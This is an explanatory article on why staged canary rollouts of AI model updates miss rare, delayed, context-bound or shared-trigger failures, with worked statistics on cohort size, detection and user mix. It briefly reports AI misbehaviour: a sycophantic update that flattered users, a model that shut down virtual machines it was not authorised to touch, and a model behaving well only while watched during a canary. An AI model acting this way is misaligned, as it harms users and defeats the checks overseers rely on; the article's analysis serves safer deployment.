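# Why staged rollouts of AI model updates can miss rare and delayed failures

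## What a staged rollout is and what it must do to catch a failure

A staged rollout releases a software update to growing shares of users or traffic, with a check before each increase. Engineers also call it a phased, gradual or incremental rollout. Large online services have worked this way for well over a decade, and AI developers now do the same when they replace one version of a model with another. Tests before release cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, so some defects reach the public. Releasing in stages is meant to limit the damage from these defects, which would otherwise reach every user at once. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance for reliability engineers, attributes most of the company's incidents to pushes of new software or configuration.

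The canary cohort is the first small group of users, sessions or requests on the new version. The name comes from the caged canaries that coal miners carried underground because gas overcame the birds before it overcame the miners. A canary is more sensitive to gas than a miner because it is small and breathes fast, but the first 1% of a model's users are usually no more sensitive to a defect than the other 99%.

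### From offline tests to full release

Developers first test a model update offline, before the public uses it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The company uses evaluation datasets to measure mathematics, coding and chat performance. Experts talk with the model and judge its behaviour, and safety evaluations can block a launch. A small number of users then try the new version, and if the results look good, the company releases it to everyone. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar process for the Claude models, which go through benchmarks, safety evaluations and engineers' spot checks before release to small canary groups.

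While the canary cohort uses the new version, a control group of comparable users or traffic stays on the old one. Without a control group, engineers can only compare today with yesterday, and people use a service differently on Sundays and Mondays even when the software hasn't changed. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide from the open-source release tool Spinnaker, advises teams to start a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary and give it the same amount and type of traffic, so that the version is the main difference between them. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), a study of software releases at Microsoft, reports that watching a metric over time reliably reveals only changes of roughly 10% or more, while a randomised comparison can often reveal changes below 1%.

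The observation window is how long a team watches one stage before deciding what to do next. The team can then promote the update to a larger share of users, hold it at its current share, or roll it back by returning users to the old version.

Software can make much of this decision. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a Google system that compares the canary with the control on measures such as crash rate and returns a pass or a fail. The release tool then continues the rollout, rolls it back or alerts a human. The system checks only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, so a fault that both versions share can pass.

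### Canary releases, A/B tests and the time they take

An A/B test also gives two groups different versions and compares the results, and Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, says that canary releases are used to detect problems and regressions, while A/B tests are used to test a hypothesis about product variants, such as that users prefer one of them. According to the article, a canary rollout should finish in minutes or hours, whereas an A/B test may need days to reach statistical significance.

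A few minutes of data can be enough to catch an obvious fault, and Davidovič and Beyer's system needs at least five. In Google's worked example, a new version fails 20% of its requests, which is easy to see by comparing the error rate for each version. The error rate doesn't reveal that a model has become slightly more careless or gives bad advice in one unusual situation. AI developers also blur the distinction between checking for faults and running an A/B test. OpenAI's small test before launch is an A/B test on user ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and the company treats the result as evidence for or against release.

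Published advice on size and duration varies a great deal. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends that teams building on language models send 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt, watch it for 24 to 48 hours and roll back if the measures fall. This is a rule of thumb, and Commey did not test how many regressions it catches. The Microsoft schedule is far slower:

| Group in Xia and colleagues | Users | Time |
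|---|---|---|
| Developers and volunteer employees | Under one hundred to several hundred | Days to 1 week |
| Employees who use the product regularly | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks |
| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer |

Those figures come from office software in 2017 and 2018, where the main worries were crashes and falling use. Google gives no fixed number, but says a canary should be large enough and run long enough to represent the full deployment. It also points out that a team releasing daily cannot watch each version for a week if it runs one canary at a time. The release schedule can therefore determine how long a team watches each version, regardless of how long a failure might take to appear.

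### Four conditions for preventing harm

A staged rollout protects the wider public from a failure only if four things happen. The condition that triggers the failure must occur in the cohort. The failure must appear within the observation window. Monitoring must detect it. A person or an automatic rule must then stop the expansion in time.

Let *t* be the probability that the trigger occurs in the cohort. Let *a* be the probability that the failure then appears within the window, *r* the probability that monitoring recognises a failure that has appeared, and *s* the probability that recognition leads to a stop in time. The probability of prevention is

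P(prevention) = *t* × *a* × *r* × *s*.

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, so the four can be multiplied even if they are not independent. Because no factor exceeds 1, the product cannot exceed the smallest one. If the trigger has a 2% chance of occurring in the cohort and each of the other three steps succeeds 99% of the time, the rollout has a 1.94% chance of preventing the harm. Perfect monitoring, a perfect window and an instant stop would raise that only to 2%. Moderate weaknesses also compound, so four factors of 0.8 give only 0.41.

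One change to a rollout can improve several factors at once. For instance, a longer window gives the trigger more time to occur and a slow failure more time to appear. But better dashboards can't help catch a failure if the cohort never meets the trigger.

Whether the trigger occurs depends on exposure, which is how many chances the cohort has had to meet the conditions for the failure. Google warns that a handful of queries gives no useful signal when requests vary. Even a million requests can fail to reveal the problem if none of them meets those conditions.

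Recognizing a failure depends on detection sensitivity, the factor *r* above. If the version that fails 20% of its requests receives 5% of traffic, the error rate of the whole service is 1%, which may look like ordinary noise until somebody measures the canary and control separately. Model failures can be harder to detect because a harmful answer can arrive promptly and without an error code. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked an update that the company withdrew days later because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

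Stopping a bad update depends partly on organisation. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes release rules for AI agents that modify their own prompts, tools or memory. The rules require an explicit stop condition for the canary and explicit authority to stop it. Lonkar has tried the statistical part only in simulation, but this requirement does not depend on the simulation, because *s* stays near zero if nobody has the power to act on an alarm. Lonkar also notes that rollback restores a configuration but cannot undo irreversible actions in the outside world. For example, restoring the old version does not bring back a payment the agent has already sent. A successful rollout keeps harm from spreading beyond the canary cohort, but does not undo the harm that cohort has already suffered.

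All four probabilities can be high for faults that are frequent, quick to appear and easy to measure. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Although this is the company's own figure, it is a large reduction for an inexpensive precaution.

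### Four kinds of failure

Some failures affect requests at random. In August 2025, a faulty configuration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates) that did not belong in the answer. A user who wrote in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply. The fault could affect any request to the models on those servers, so the chance of seeing it grows with the number of requests, and it matters little which users send them.

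Other failures, called rare-trigger failures, occur only in a context that few users have, such as a type of input, a configuration or a situation. Another of the 2025 bugs that Anthropic reported caused a step in choosing the next token to return wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests that the hardware processes together) and model configurations. The context can also depend on the user. For example, an updated model might misread dosage tables in one language and handle everything else well. The total number of requests overstates exposure to these failures, because only requests with the relevant context count. Xia and colleagues warn that problems in a segment will probably go unnoticed if the release group contains little of that segment.

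Delayed-onset failures appear only after many turns, hours of work or days of use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one in the company's coding tool. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Engineers could not have seen the fault in short sessions, no matter how many they watched. Real failures often belong to more than one kind, and this one was also context-bound because it affected only sessions with a long pause.

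The remaining kind of failure has a shared trigger, a date or outside event that reaches all running copies of a model at about the same time. For example, an update might miscalculate deadlines from 1 January onward. A canary in November could not reveal the error, whatever the canary's size, and every copy would encounter the condition within hours on New Year's Day. Heavy load is a similar trigger. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under load, so a canary at a quiet hour will probably miss them.

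None of these failures requires the model to try to hide anything. Anthropic traced the stray characters and the faulty token selection to its serving infrastructure, and the forgetful sessions to the software around the model. OpenAI's early assessment of its flattering update was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined badly. A model that deliberately behaved well during the canary stage would be harder to catch, but a rollout can also miss a dangerous failure simply because the conditions for it did not arise.

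### A worked example: 100 million requests a day

Suppose a service answers 100 million requests a day. Its developer releases a model update to 1% of traffic, then 10%, then 50%, for one day each, and then to everyone. Users who receive the new version keep it as the rollout expands, and traffic is the same every day.

| Day | Share on the new version | Requests that day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
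| 1 | 1% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2 | 10% | 10 million | 11 million |
| 3 | 50% | 50 million | 61 million |
| 4 | 100% | 100 million | 161 million |

A fault that randomly affects one request in 100,000 would occur about ten times on the first day. A fault tied to a context found in one request in ten million would occur, on average, 0.1 times that day and about six times before full release, even if the model failed every time that context came up. Monitoring would have to find those six failures among 61 million answers. When the update reaches everyone, no user has had the new version for more than three days, so a failure that needs a week of use cannot have appeared yet. If the developer runs this schedule in November, the New Year fault will not appear in either the 1% stage or the 50% stage.

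## Choosing the cohort size for rare failures

In that rollout, the fault that affects one request in ten million occurs an average of 0.1 times on the first day. To choose a cohort size, a team also needs to know the probability that the fault occurs at least once before the update spreads. The arithmetic is simplest if requests fail independently of one another and monitoring detects every failure. Real services seldom meet either condition, which usually makes a rollout less likely to catch rare failures.

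### The chance of at least one failure

Let *p* be the probability that a request fails and *n* the number of requests the cohort makes. One request succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*).

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Under it, the chance of seeing at least one failure depends only on *np*, the expected number of failures, so a cohort ten times larger makes up for a failure ten times rarer. If *np* is 1, that chance is 63%, which means that more than a third of such cohorts will have no failures.

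Here *p* is an average over all traffic. If a context turns up in one request in a million and the model fails in a tenth of those cases, *p* is one in ten million. The formula also works when some requests are riskier than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own elicitation probability, the probability that a single sampled response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that this probability is small but nonzero for many queries, so a query that looks safe on one try can fail on another. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i*. When these probabilities are small, using the average *p* for every query gives almost the same result, provided that the cohort's queries resemble everyone else's.

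### What a clean result rules out

Even if *n* requests produce no failure, the failure could still exist. A failure rate *p* is implausible if it would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in those requests. The boundary is the rate at which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate when *n* requests produce no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for *n* above 30, as a check on reports of operations with no complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without cardiac monitoring. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac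 arrest. The upper bound is 3%, so the record is consistent with the policy harming nobody or harming one patient in 40.

By the same reasoning, if a canary handles one million requests on its first day without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million. At 100 million requests a day after full release, that rate would produce 300 failures a day, so the clean first day rules out only rates higher than that.

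The failure count must also be exactly zero. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% does not establish a count of zero unless the report also gives the denominator and the rounding convention. A dashboard that rounds percentages to two decimal places shows 0.00% for up to 49 failures in a million requests.

A clean test result is weaker evidence when the suspected failure is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how probable a clean result is under two failure rates. With 520 test prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as probable if the model fails once in 200 prompts as if it fails once in 100. For failure rates of one in 2,000 and one in 1,000, the ratio is only 1.3, so a clean result is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

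Before the canary, a team might think there is a 50% chance that the update has a one-in-ten-million fault that the old version lacks. A clean first day is certain if the fault is absent and about 90% likely if it is present, so after one the team should lower its estimate only to 47.5%. Kaur still sees value in clean results, because when a failure would be common if it existed, its absence can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure.

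Teams check rollout data repeatedly, which can invalidate some statistical bounds. The rule of three remains valid under repeated checks as long as the team counts from the first request and drops the claim when a failure occurs. It becomes invalid if the team restarts the count after each failure. At a true failure rate of 3/*n*, a run of *n* requests has a 5% chance of having no failures. A team that patches and restarts after each failure, for up to five runs, has a 23% chance of getting a run with no failures, even if none of the patches works.

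A clean record for one type of failure also doesn't show how many other types exist. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next output contains a type of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound holds however often a developer checks it and whenever testing stops. It builds on an estimate I. J. Good published in 1953, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a million canary requests revealed 20 types of failure, eight of them only once, the estimate would be eight in a million. At a full-release volume of 100 million requests a day, about 800 a day would then fail in ways the canary had not shown.

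### How long a 1% stage needs

The rule of three also implies that a cohort needs about 3/*p* requests for a 95% chance of at least one failure. The 1% stage in the example service handles one million requests a day.

| Failure rate | Requests needed | Time at the 1% stage | Failures expected per day at full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.3 days | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 days | 100 |
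| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30 days | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 300 days | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 8 years | 0.1 |

The last column is the number of daily requests multiplied by the failure rate. A failure with a rate of one in 100 million would probably not appear during two weeks at 1%, but would then occur about once a day in public use. A failure with a rate of one in ten million would have about a 25% chance of not appearing in those two weeks, and would then occur about ten times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that events almost impossible to observe in testing become noticeably frequent at the scale of public use.

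Commey's rule of thumb, 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, would give this service between 5 million and 20 million requests. Five million requests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs about once in 1.7 million requests, and 20 million are enough for one that occurs about once in 6.7 million. A service with a thousandth of the traffic would need a thousand times as long to collect as many requests at the same percentage, because *n* also depends on total traffic.

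A team can shorten the wait by enlarging the cohort. A 30% cohort would collect the 30 million requests needed for a one-in-ten-million failure in one day. A larger cohort doesn't increase the average number of failures before discovery. The first failure appears after an average of ten million requests, whether they arrive over ten days at 1% or in under two and a half hours at full release.

The extra harm from a larger cohort comes after the first failure, while the team confirms the problem and rolls back the update. If that takes a day, an average of 0.1 further failures occur in the 1% cohort, three in the 30% cohort and ten in a full release. A small cohort therefore prevents more failures when the team reacts slowly.

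A cohort sized by the usual method for A/B tests can be too small to catch rare failures. Xia and colleagues start from the smallest change in an average that the team wants to detect, and the number of users needed grows with the inverse square of that change. For a crash measure in Office 365, detecting a 10% change in the earliest group of users took at least seven days. Fourteen days would have lowered the smallest detectable change only to about 8%, because the second week brought in few new users, so they judged seven days the best choice. That was a sensible way to look for a rise in crashes, but a failure in one request in ten million barely moves an average and may not occur at all in a cohort large enough for the A/B test.

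### One failure in ten million, stage by stage

For a failure rate of one in ten million, the three one-day stages have these chances of producing at least one failure:

- The 1% stage has one million requests and an expected count of 0.1, which gives a chance of about 10%.
- The 10% stage has ten million requests and an expected count of 1, which gives 63%.
- The 50% stage has 50 million requests and an expected count of 5, which gives 99%.

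Drug-safety researchers use the same arithmetic. *A practical handbook on the pharmacovigilance of antimalarial medicines*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), gives a 9.52% chance of seeing at least one case among 500 patients of a reaction that affects one in 5,000. The expected count is again 0.1. For a reaction that affects one in 1,000, the chance is 63.21% with 1,000 patients and 99.33% with 5,000.

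The failure will almost certainly occur during the rollout before full release, but probably not while the cohort is small. The first failure has a 10% chance of occurring at the 1% stage, a 57% chance at the 10% stage and a 33% chance at the 50% stage. So in nine rollouts out of ten, at least a tenth of users have the update before anyone could have noticed the fault, and in one out of three, half of users have it.

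Staging still reduces the harm. If the team stops at the end of the day on which the first failure occurs, the fault causes about 2.7 failures on average, compared with about ten on the first day of a release to everybody at once. Most of the reduction comes from the 10% and 50% stages, so a team that treats the 1% stage as its safety test and hurries through the rest loses most of the protection.

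### When monitoring misses failures or the team waits for three

So far, monitoring has recognised every failure. With a detection sensitivity of *r*, recognised failures arrive at a rate of *pr*, and a 95% chance of recognising at least one requires about

*n* = 3/(*pr*) requests.

If monitoring detects only one failure in ten, the 1% stage needs 300 days instead of 30 for a fault that affects one request in ten million. After a clean result, the upper bound on the failure rate rises by the same factor, from 3/*n* to 3/(*nr*), where *n* is the number of requests and *r* is the fraction of failures detected.

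A sensitivity of one in ten is not an extreme assumption in medicine. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* advises analysts to repeat their calculations with the number of observed cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. Users may likewise miss a subtly wrong answer from a model or not bother to report it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, when a study is said to have found no harm, how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A canary report that gives only the number of requests does not show how thorough the detection methods were.

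Sensitivity also depends on what the team counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures at full scale under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds answers that should have been refusals, and the broadest also includes gibberish. The same model's measured failure rate can therefore differ even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Kaur notes that a stricter automated judge can raise the measured rate of a rare harm enough for a feasible test to detect it. This helps only if the extra cases are relevant to the harm, and a judge that flags more answers may also add background noise.

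Automated judges miss some failures and flag some acceptable answers as failures. Li and colleagues extend their method to combine labels from an automated judge, such as another language model, with a smaller number of verified labels, so that the judge's errors don't invalidate the bound. In a canary, a team could use this to screen many answers while checking only some of them by hand.

A team may also wait for several reports before it acts. WHO says that a meaningful assessment of a drug reaction mostly requires at least three events, which is why its handbook aims for 10,000 patients, although 3,000 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing one event with an incidence of one in 1,000. If λ is the expected number of recognised failures, the chance of at least three is

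P(at least three) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2).

This reaches 95% when λ is about 6.3. The requirement rises to 6.3/(*pr*), slightly more than double. For the one-in-ten-million failure, the cumulative chances are:

| By the end of | One failure, all recognised | One report, 1 in 10 recognised | Three failures, all recognised | Three reports, 1 in 10 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% stage | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | Below 0.001% |
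| 10% stage | 67% | 10% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 50% stage | 99.8% | 46% | 94% | 2.4% |

Combining poor sensitivity with a three-report requirement cuts the chance of discovery from near certainty to 2.4%, even though the rollout schedule is the same in every column. For this failure, the team would gain more by recognising the cases it already has, or reacting to just one of them, than by adding a few days to the 1% stage.

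### How serious the failure would be

Whether an upper bound on failures is low enough depends on how much harm each failure does. After a first day with no observed failures, up to 300 failures a day at full release remain plausible. That may be tolerable among 100 million if the failure is a rude answer, but it would be a disaster if the failure is an AI agent deleting a customer's database.

Even if all three stages finish with no failures in 61 million requests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 20 million. At full release, a rate that high would cause nearly five destructive actions a day, or about 1,800 a year.

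A team can instead start with the number of failures it could accept. To show with 95% confidence that an update would cause at most one destructive action a year at full traffic, the team would need to observe zero failures over three years at full traffic, or over 300 years at 1% of traffic. No adjustment to an ordinary canary stage would make that test short enough to be practical. Kaur similarly argues that for harms too rare for any feasible number of tests, developers should require other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

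Severity should also affect how many reports the team waits for. WHO makes an exception to its three-event guideline because one serious event can be clinically significant, and Jones and colleagues note that a single failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. A release plan could require several complaints about tone before a pause, but only one credible report of deleted data. Lowering the threshold from three reports to one reduces the expected number of reports needed for a 95% chance of reaching it from 6.3 to 3.

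### Why the independence assumption flatters a rollout

All these figures hold only if each request is an independent chance to find the failure. But many requests come from the same long session, the same user or a few organisations that use the model in similar ways. If one of these requests doesn't trigger the failure, the others like it probably won't either, so together they provide less information than the same number of independent requests would.

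Suppose a fault still affects one request in ten million on average, but always occurs in runs of 20 within one coding session. The expected number of failures on the first day is still 0.1, but an affected session now occurs only once in 200 million requests. The chance of seeing any failure on the first day therefore falls from about 10% to 0.5%. By the end of the 50% stage, that chance is 26%, compared with 99.8% if failures were independent. At full release, the public would still experience ten failures a day on average, grouped into one bad session every two days.

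For less extreme clustering, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of related trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the sample is as informative as an independent sample about 29% of its size. A million canary requests grouped this way without a failure would give an upper bound of roughly ten failures per million, instead of the three for independent requests.

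Dependence between sessions can occasionally help. A team that deliberately spreads its cohort across different languages, tools and types of customer may find a failure sooner than the formula predicts. In an ordinary cohort without this design, repeated sessions and similar users make the formula overstate the chance of finding a failure, so a rollout with no failures is less reassuring than it appears.

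Agents add another form of dependence because one attempt can build on the last. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps and an agent that has failed all ten test attempts at each step. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts in deployment while the chance of completing the task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the same test results support only ten attempts at that level of risk and confidence.

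They also show that a calculation that assumes independent attempts can be wrong when the attempts share a hidden cause. In their example, one hidden variable decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds, and it is favourable with probability 1%. Each attempt therefore has a 1% chance of success. Two independent attempts would both succeed with probability one in 10,000, but here the probability is still 1% because the attempts succeed or fail together. A server setting can have the same effect in a canary. If a fault appears only under one setting and every canary server uses another, even a million clean requests would not test the faulty setting.

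## Choosing which users go first

Teams usually start with employees, volunteers, one region, one customer tier or a random sample of users, and each of these groups leaves out different situations. A canary release can't test the model in a language that nobody in the group writes, or with a database that none of them has connected to it.

### Five common cohorts

Employees are the easiest users to watch and to reach when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before more staff could use the model as a coding agent. Monitoring software alerted people who could stop a task. When a model might do serious damage, starting with staff makes sense even if they use it differently from the public.

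The first users to receive an update can differ greatly from the public. Xia and colleagues observed that Microsoft's employees used its products in fairly uniform ways because they worked for one organisation on similar tasks. The outside volunteers who came next were more diverse and likely to trigger new bugs. Employees may also have a different build from the public, as some Anthropic staff did in the company's 2026 Claude Code incident.

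Volunteers tend to give precise feedback, but the people who sign up for early versions are often enthusiasts, developers and system administrators. In 2017, Microsoft's Word team had its volunteers test a new default view for Android devices, and most of those who commented liked it because it made editing easier. Engagement rose only among the roughly 30% of the group who created or edited a document during the test. It fell among the rest, who only opened and read documents, and the team redesigned the feature. The team could see the problem only because the group included readers as well as editors.

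A cohort from one region is easy to define, but it mostly contains that region's languages. A cohort from one customer tier can leave out whole types of work. One example is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations. About 67% contained two user messages or fewer, and 3% were a single greeting. Free users may bring more demanding tasks today, but a team shouldn't count on them for many long tasks that involve business software.

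In a random sample, every user has the same chance of selection, so common contexts appear in roughly their true proportions, but rare ones may not appear at all. The first day's data can also be skewed. Xia and colleagues note that people install an update at different times, and early adopters come first. A hosted model needs no installation, but daily users still contribute more to the first day's data than monthly users.

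Microsoft runs a randomised comparison within each release group, which shows what the update does to that group. Having a control group doesn't make the release group representative of all users, so a statistically sound comparison among employees can still give the wrong answer for everyone else.

### Differences that can change the failure rate

Language is one such difference. *MAPS* (2025), a benchmark that covers English and eleven other languages, found that AI agents were notably worse at their tasks and less secure outside English. The decline varied by task and grew with the share of the input that was not in English. A user's country is therefore only a rough guide to exposure, since someone in Warsaw might ask a question in Polish about a long English contract. These results make a clean rollout among English speakers weak evidence about everyone else. However, the tests compared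 languages rather than successive versions of a model, so they don't show that an update is more likely to cause failures in Polish than in English.

The first group of users can also miss failures that depend on how businesses configure the model. Businesses that build on a model often write their own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took actions beyond what the user had intended, and that this tendency could be stronger when the system prompt emphasised persistence. A cohort without such prompts could make the model look more restrained than it would be for some business customers.

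Rules about when a model must ask for confirmation can greatly affect how often it causes unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or data leaks. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of cases without a confirmation policy and 8.0% with the policy that users receive by default. Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface (API) can customise the policy, so results from a cohort of ordinary users might understate the risk for some developers. In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra's rates were 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it, so a team can't safely assume that a setting will matter as much as it did in the previous release.

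Some failures can happen only when a model has both a connected tool and permission to use it destructively. In one case inside OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and stopped the processes running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. Users who only chat with the model can't encounter this failure, however many messages they send.

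Sheahan and Carroll found a related gap when they used WildChat to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real use. The estimates were within about a factor of three on average, but were much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. They reported that the errors for those six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That exact multiple is doubtful, because they also reported an average error of only 3.6-fold across eight categories that include all six. It still makes sense that the errors were larger for those six, since WildChat consists mostly of short conversations with little tool use.

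The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of its coding tool, Claude Code. New users let the tool act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people gave it more autonomy as they gained experience. If the first cohort were new users, more of the model's proposed actions would wait for human approval, and some dangerous mistakes would never take effect.

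Heavy users also give models longer tasks. In the same study, Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds per turn before stopping. The longest turns revealed the most about ambitious uses of the tool. A random sample would contain mostly short turns and could easily miss a failure that appears only after hours of independent work.

Testing an update on staff first can also overstate a risk. OpenAI's employees often use the highest reasoning setting, which makes a model spend more effort on a problem. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at those settings partly explains why it overreached more often than its predecessor. The company warns that its internal results do not directly measure safety for outside users, because employees use the model differently. Testing on staff could therefore overstate the rate of overreach and still miss a failure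 that occurs only in Polish.

### Counting organisations instead of requests

Requests are the wrong unit when a failure depends on something that all of an organisation's requests share. Suppose the example service's usual 100 million requests a day come from 50,000 organisations sending 2,000 each. Five of these organisations have an unusual combination of database and permissions, and the new version fails on every request they send.

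Suppose a failure affects one in 10,000 requests overall but occurs in only five organisations. If the team assigns whole organisations to the first cohort, it can find the failure only if the cohort includes at least one of those five. Treating requests as independent would hide this problem, because the expected count would be 100 failures in a first day of one million requests, and discovery would seem certain.

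Let *f* be the fraction of organisations in the cohort and *k* the number with the triggering configuration. The chance of including at least one is

P(at least one affected organisation) ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *k* = 5, the chances are:

| Share of organisations | Organisations in the cohort | Requests per day | Chance of including an affected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1 million | 5% |
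| 10% | 5,000 | 10 million | 41% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 50 million | 97% |

Watching the same 500 organisations for a month would produce 30 million requests, but the chance that the group includes any of the five affected customers would stay at 5%. Only observing other organisations could raise it. A clean result also doesn't rule out far more than five affected customers. If nearly 300 organisations had the configuration, a random 1% cohort would still have a 5% chance of missing them all.

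The team could instead send 1% of every organisation's requests to the new version. All five affected organisations would then encounter the failure on the first day, about 20 times each. The expected number of failed requests is 100 under either method, but the chance of discovery rises from 5% to near certainty. The drawback is that five customers would have a problem on the first day, when usually none would.

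Splitting requests this way also makes some failures harder to find. If a conversation switches between versions, a fault that builds up over many turns may never develop. Assigning each whole session to one version avoids that problem and still reaches many organisations, but it can't reveal a fault that appears only after several days of continuous use. A team could assign sessions at random in one part of the cohort and keep a few organisations entirely on the new version in another.

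The right unit depends on the suspected trigger. It might be a language for a translation fault, or a combination of tools and access rights for a permissions fault. Since nobody knows every trigger in advance, a canary report should give the number of organisations, languages and tool combinations in the cohort as well as the number of requests.

### How the mix of users can hide a failure

A cohort can contain many independent users and still give a misleading failure rate. Suppose half of all requests come from group A, where the update fails once in 10 million requests, and the other half come from group B, where it fails once in 100,000. The overall rate is the average of the two, about one in 198,000.

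If only group A goes first, the cohort's rate is about 50 times too low. The effect on a day with one million requests is:

| Cohort | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Rate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 0.1 | 10% | 50 |
| 90% from A, 10% from B | 1.1 | 66% | 4.6 |
| Half from each | 5 | 99% | 1 |

At full release, the service would have about 505 failures a day, but a team that extrapolated from A's true rate would expect ten. Collecting more requests from A would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 50 times too low. Moving a tenth of the cohort's requests to B raises the chance of discovering the failure on the first day from 10% to 66%.

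A team can correct an uneven mix by reweighting the results. It calculates the failure rate separately for each group and then averages these rates according to each group's share of the full population. The estimate is

overall rate = Σ *w*₉ × (*k*₉ / *n*₉),

where, for each group *g*, *w* is its share of all requests, *k* is its number of failures in the cohort and *n* is its number of requests there.

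Suppose a cohort sends nine million requests from A and one million from B. The expected counts are 0.9 failures in A and ten in B. Dividing all the failures by all the requests would give a rate 4.6 times too low. Weighting the two groups' rates equally gives the correct rate, about one in 198,000.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Each failure in B moves the weighted estimate five times as much as it would move the unweighted one, so chance variation in B has a larger effect. If B supplies only a few hundred requests and none fails, reweighting can't show that B is safe. The team still needs a separate upper bound on B's failure rate, based on B's own number of requests.

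### Recruiting people from rare contexts

Stratified recruitment happens earlier than reweighting, when the team is choosing users. It divides them into groups, or strata, and recruits enough people from each, even if this overrepresents small groups. Suppose a language accounts for 0.1% of all requests and the new version fails on one in 1,000 requests in that language. This failure then affects one in a million requests overall, so a random sample needs about three million requests for a 95% chance of including it. A sample drawn only from that language needs about 3,000.

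The savings depend on choosing the right groups. Ten languages, six sets of tools, three permission levels and three levels of use produce 540 combinations. The 1% stage has only 500 organisations, so it couldn't include one for each combination. A team has to choose the combinations that seem most dangerous or most likely to break, and it may choose the wrong ones.

A separate random sample partly protects against a bad choice, because it can include contexts that nobody listed. The team can use the random sample to estimate ordinary failure rates and the recruited groups to look for particular failures. It should record how it selected each user, because it needs the selection probabilities to combine the two samples correctly.

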